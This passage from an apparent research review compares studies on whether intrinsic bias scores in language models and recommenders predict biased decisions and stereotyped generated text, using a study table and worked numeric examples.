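The candidates' files also gave stereotypes little chance to affect the decision. Each file contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main version stated how much weight to give each kind. When Abdullah X removed the weights, no difference between elite and common surnames was significant after correction for multiple tests. But the files still contained the evidence, whereas an ambiguous WinoBias sentence gives a model only the stereotype to use.

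### Do the findings conflict?

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of "intrinsic". Several studies measured which words a model prefers in its output, and this report would count that measure as extrinsic.

| Study | What it counted as intrinsic bias | What it compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Similarity of word vectors | Altered embeddings | No reliable link |
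| Katô and Miyao | The same, with matched words | Altered embeddings | Strong for coreference only |
| Cao and colleagues | Similarity of vectors; probabilities of words and sentences | Different models | Mostly weak links |
| Steed and colleagues | Probabilities of words | One model with different starting weights | Little carried over |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Probabilities of answers | Occupations within each model | Strong link |
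| Arzaghi and colleagues | Probabilities of "women" and "men" | Models before and after retraining | Small gains in fairness |
| Abdullah X | Points given in a reply | Different models | No reliable link |

The comparisons in the third column also measure different things. Suppose Model A has intrinsic scores of 40 for surgeons and −40 for nurses, and decision gaps of 4 and −4. Model B has intrinsic scores of 10 and −10, and decision gaps of 8 and −8. Within each model, the correlation between intrinsic scores and decision gaps is 1, but Model A has four times the intrinsic bias of Model B and half the decision bias. An auditor could use the intrinsic scores to guess which occupations to test, but she would choose the wrong model if she used them to decide which was fairer.

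So the strong correlations in "Bias after Prompting" are compatible with the weak ones between models. The intervention studies are harder to reconcile. Steed and colleagues found that removing intrinsic bias did almost nothing, while Arzaghi and colleagues found that it helped somewhat. The two studies used different models and methods, but the gains Arzaghi and colleagues found were small enough that the practical difference is modest.

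None of the three newer studies in the table used hidden states to measure intrinsic bias. Written reasoning is no substitute for hidden states, since Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* that bias in five models' step-by-step explanations mostly correlated below 0.6 with bias in their answers.

Other studies offer some evidence from hidden states. Jeliński and colleagues found that shifts in hidden states after fine-tuning tracked changes in stereotyped output, and Karvonen and Marks narrowed hiring gaps by editing race and gender directions. Both results show that hidden states can matter to outputs, but neither provides a score that an auditor could use to rank two unrelated models by how fairly they will treat job applicants.

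### The link is more direct in a recommender

In a latent factor model, the gap between men's and women's average predicted scores for a podcast depends only on the podcast's vector and the difference between the two groups' average vectors (Section 8). An erasure method such as LEACE makes those averages equal, so the gap becomes 0 for every podcast. Erasure doesn't guarantee a comparable result for a language model's answers, because later layers transform the hidden states in more complicated ways.

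Equal averages still don't guarantee equal recommendations. Suppose that after erasure, two men score 4 and 0 for a football podcast, and two women both score 2. The averages match, but if the app recommends podcasts that score above 3, it recommends this one to one of the men and neither of the women.

The experiments in Section 9 show that removing political information can change what a recommender suggests. It raised diversity in one case and lowered it in the other. There is less evidence for gender, because Resheff and colleagues didn't test whether their recommendations became less stereotyped.

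A company could test this by comparing the share of sports podcasts in men's and women's top tens before and after erasure, and by removing a random direction as a control.

### Harm without a gap in decisions

Some researchers argue that stereotypes in a model matter even if its decisions are fair. Steed and colleagues say that their results don't rule out representational harm from language models, and Abdullah X makes a similar point. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that their classification tasks cover allocative harm, and that text generation might reveal more about representational harm. A chatbot that makes every nurse in its children's stories a woman repeats a stereotype to a large audience, even though it hasn't rejected anyone's job application. By Corvi and colleagues' account, this can do harm even if no reader's opinion changes.

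The objection is that this argument is about stories, and readers never see a model's vectors. Katô and Miyao say it is unclear what harm an intrinsic measure captures. A score that doesn't predict what a model writes is no better as evidence of representational harm than as evidence of unfair hiring. Cao and colleagues tested whether models' preference for stereotyped sentences correlated with stereotypes in the text the models generated. The correlations were −0.32 for gender, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion, none of them significant. The correlation of 0.91 between toxicity associations and toxic text about gender shows that such a link can exist, but an auditor has to check for it with each measure.

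Intrinsic measures are useful because nobody can test every use of a model, and a dormant association may surface later. In GPT-2, for example, researchers could reactivate toxic vectors that had survived training. This is a good reason to look for such associations and investigate them, but they should be reported as a risk of future harm rather than as harm that has already occurred.

The argument therefore justifies testing what models write as well as what they decide. An auditor who finds that "nurse" lies close to "she" can have the model write several hundred stories about nurses, count how many of the nurses are men, and ask male and female nurses what they think of the portrayals.
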